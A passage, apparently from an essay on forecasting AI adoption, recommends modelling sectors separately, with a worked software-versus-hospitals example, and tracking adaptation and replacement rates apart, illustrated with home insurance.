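2. **Forecast each sector separately.** Suppose software and hospitals do equal amounts of work, and AI starts with 1 percent of each. In software, incumbents convert 25 percent of their remaining work a year and entrants have an advantage of 1. In hospitals, both rates are 0.05. AI does half of the combined work after about 2.7 years, but that half consists of 86 percent of the software work and only 14 percent of the hospital work. Hospitals alone take nearly 11 years to get halfway. The combined date would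 badly mislead anyone who was planning for doctors.

3. **Give adaptation and replacement separate rates, and say how each will change as AI improves.** An AI that learns a job as a new employee does would mainly help old firms convert their work. AI agents that work best in a company designed around them would mainly help entrants, until those companies ran short of capital or licenses. Different evidence bears on each rate. For home insurance, a forecaster could track the share of claims that AI settles at old insurers, and separately the share of policies that new insurers sell.
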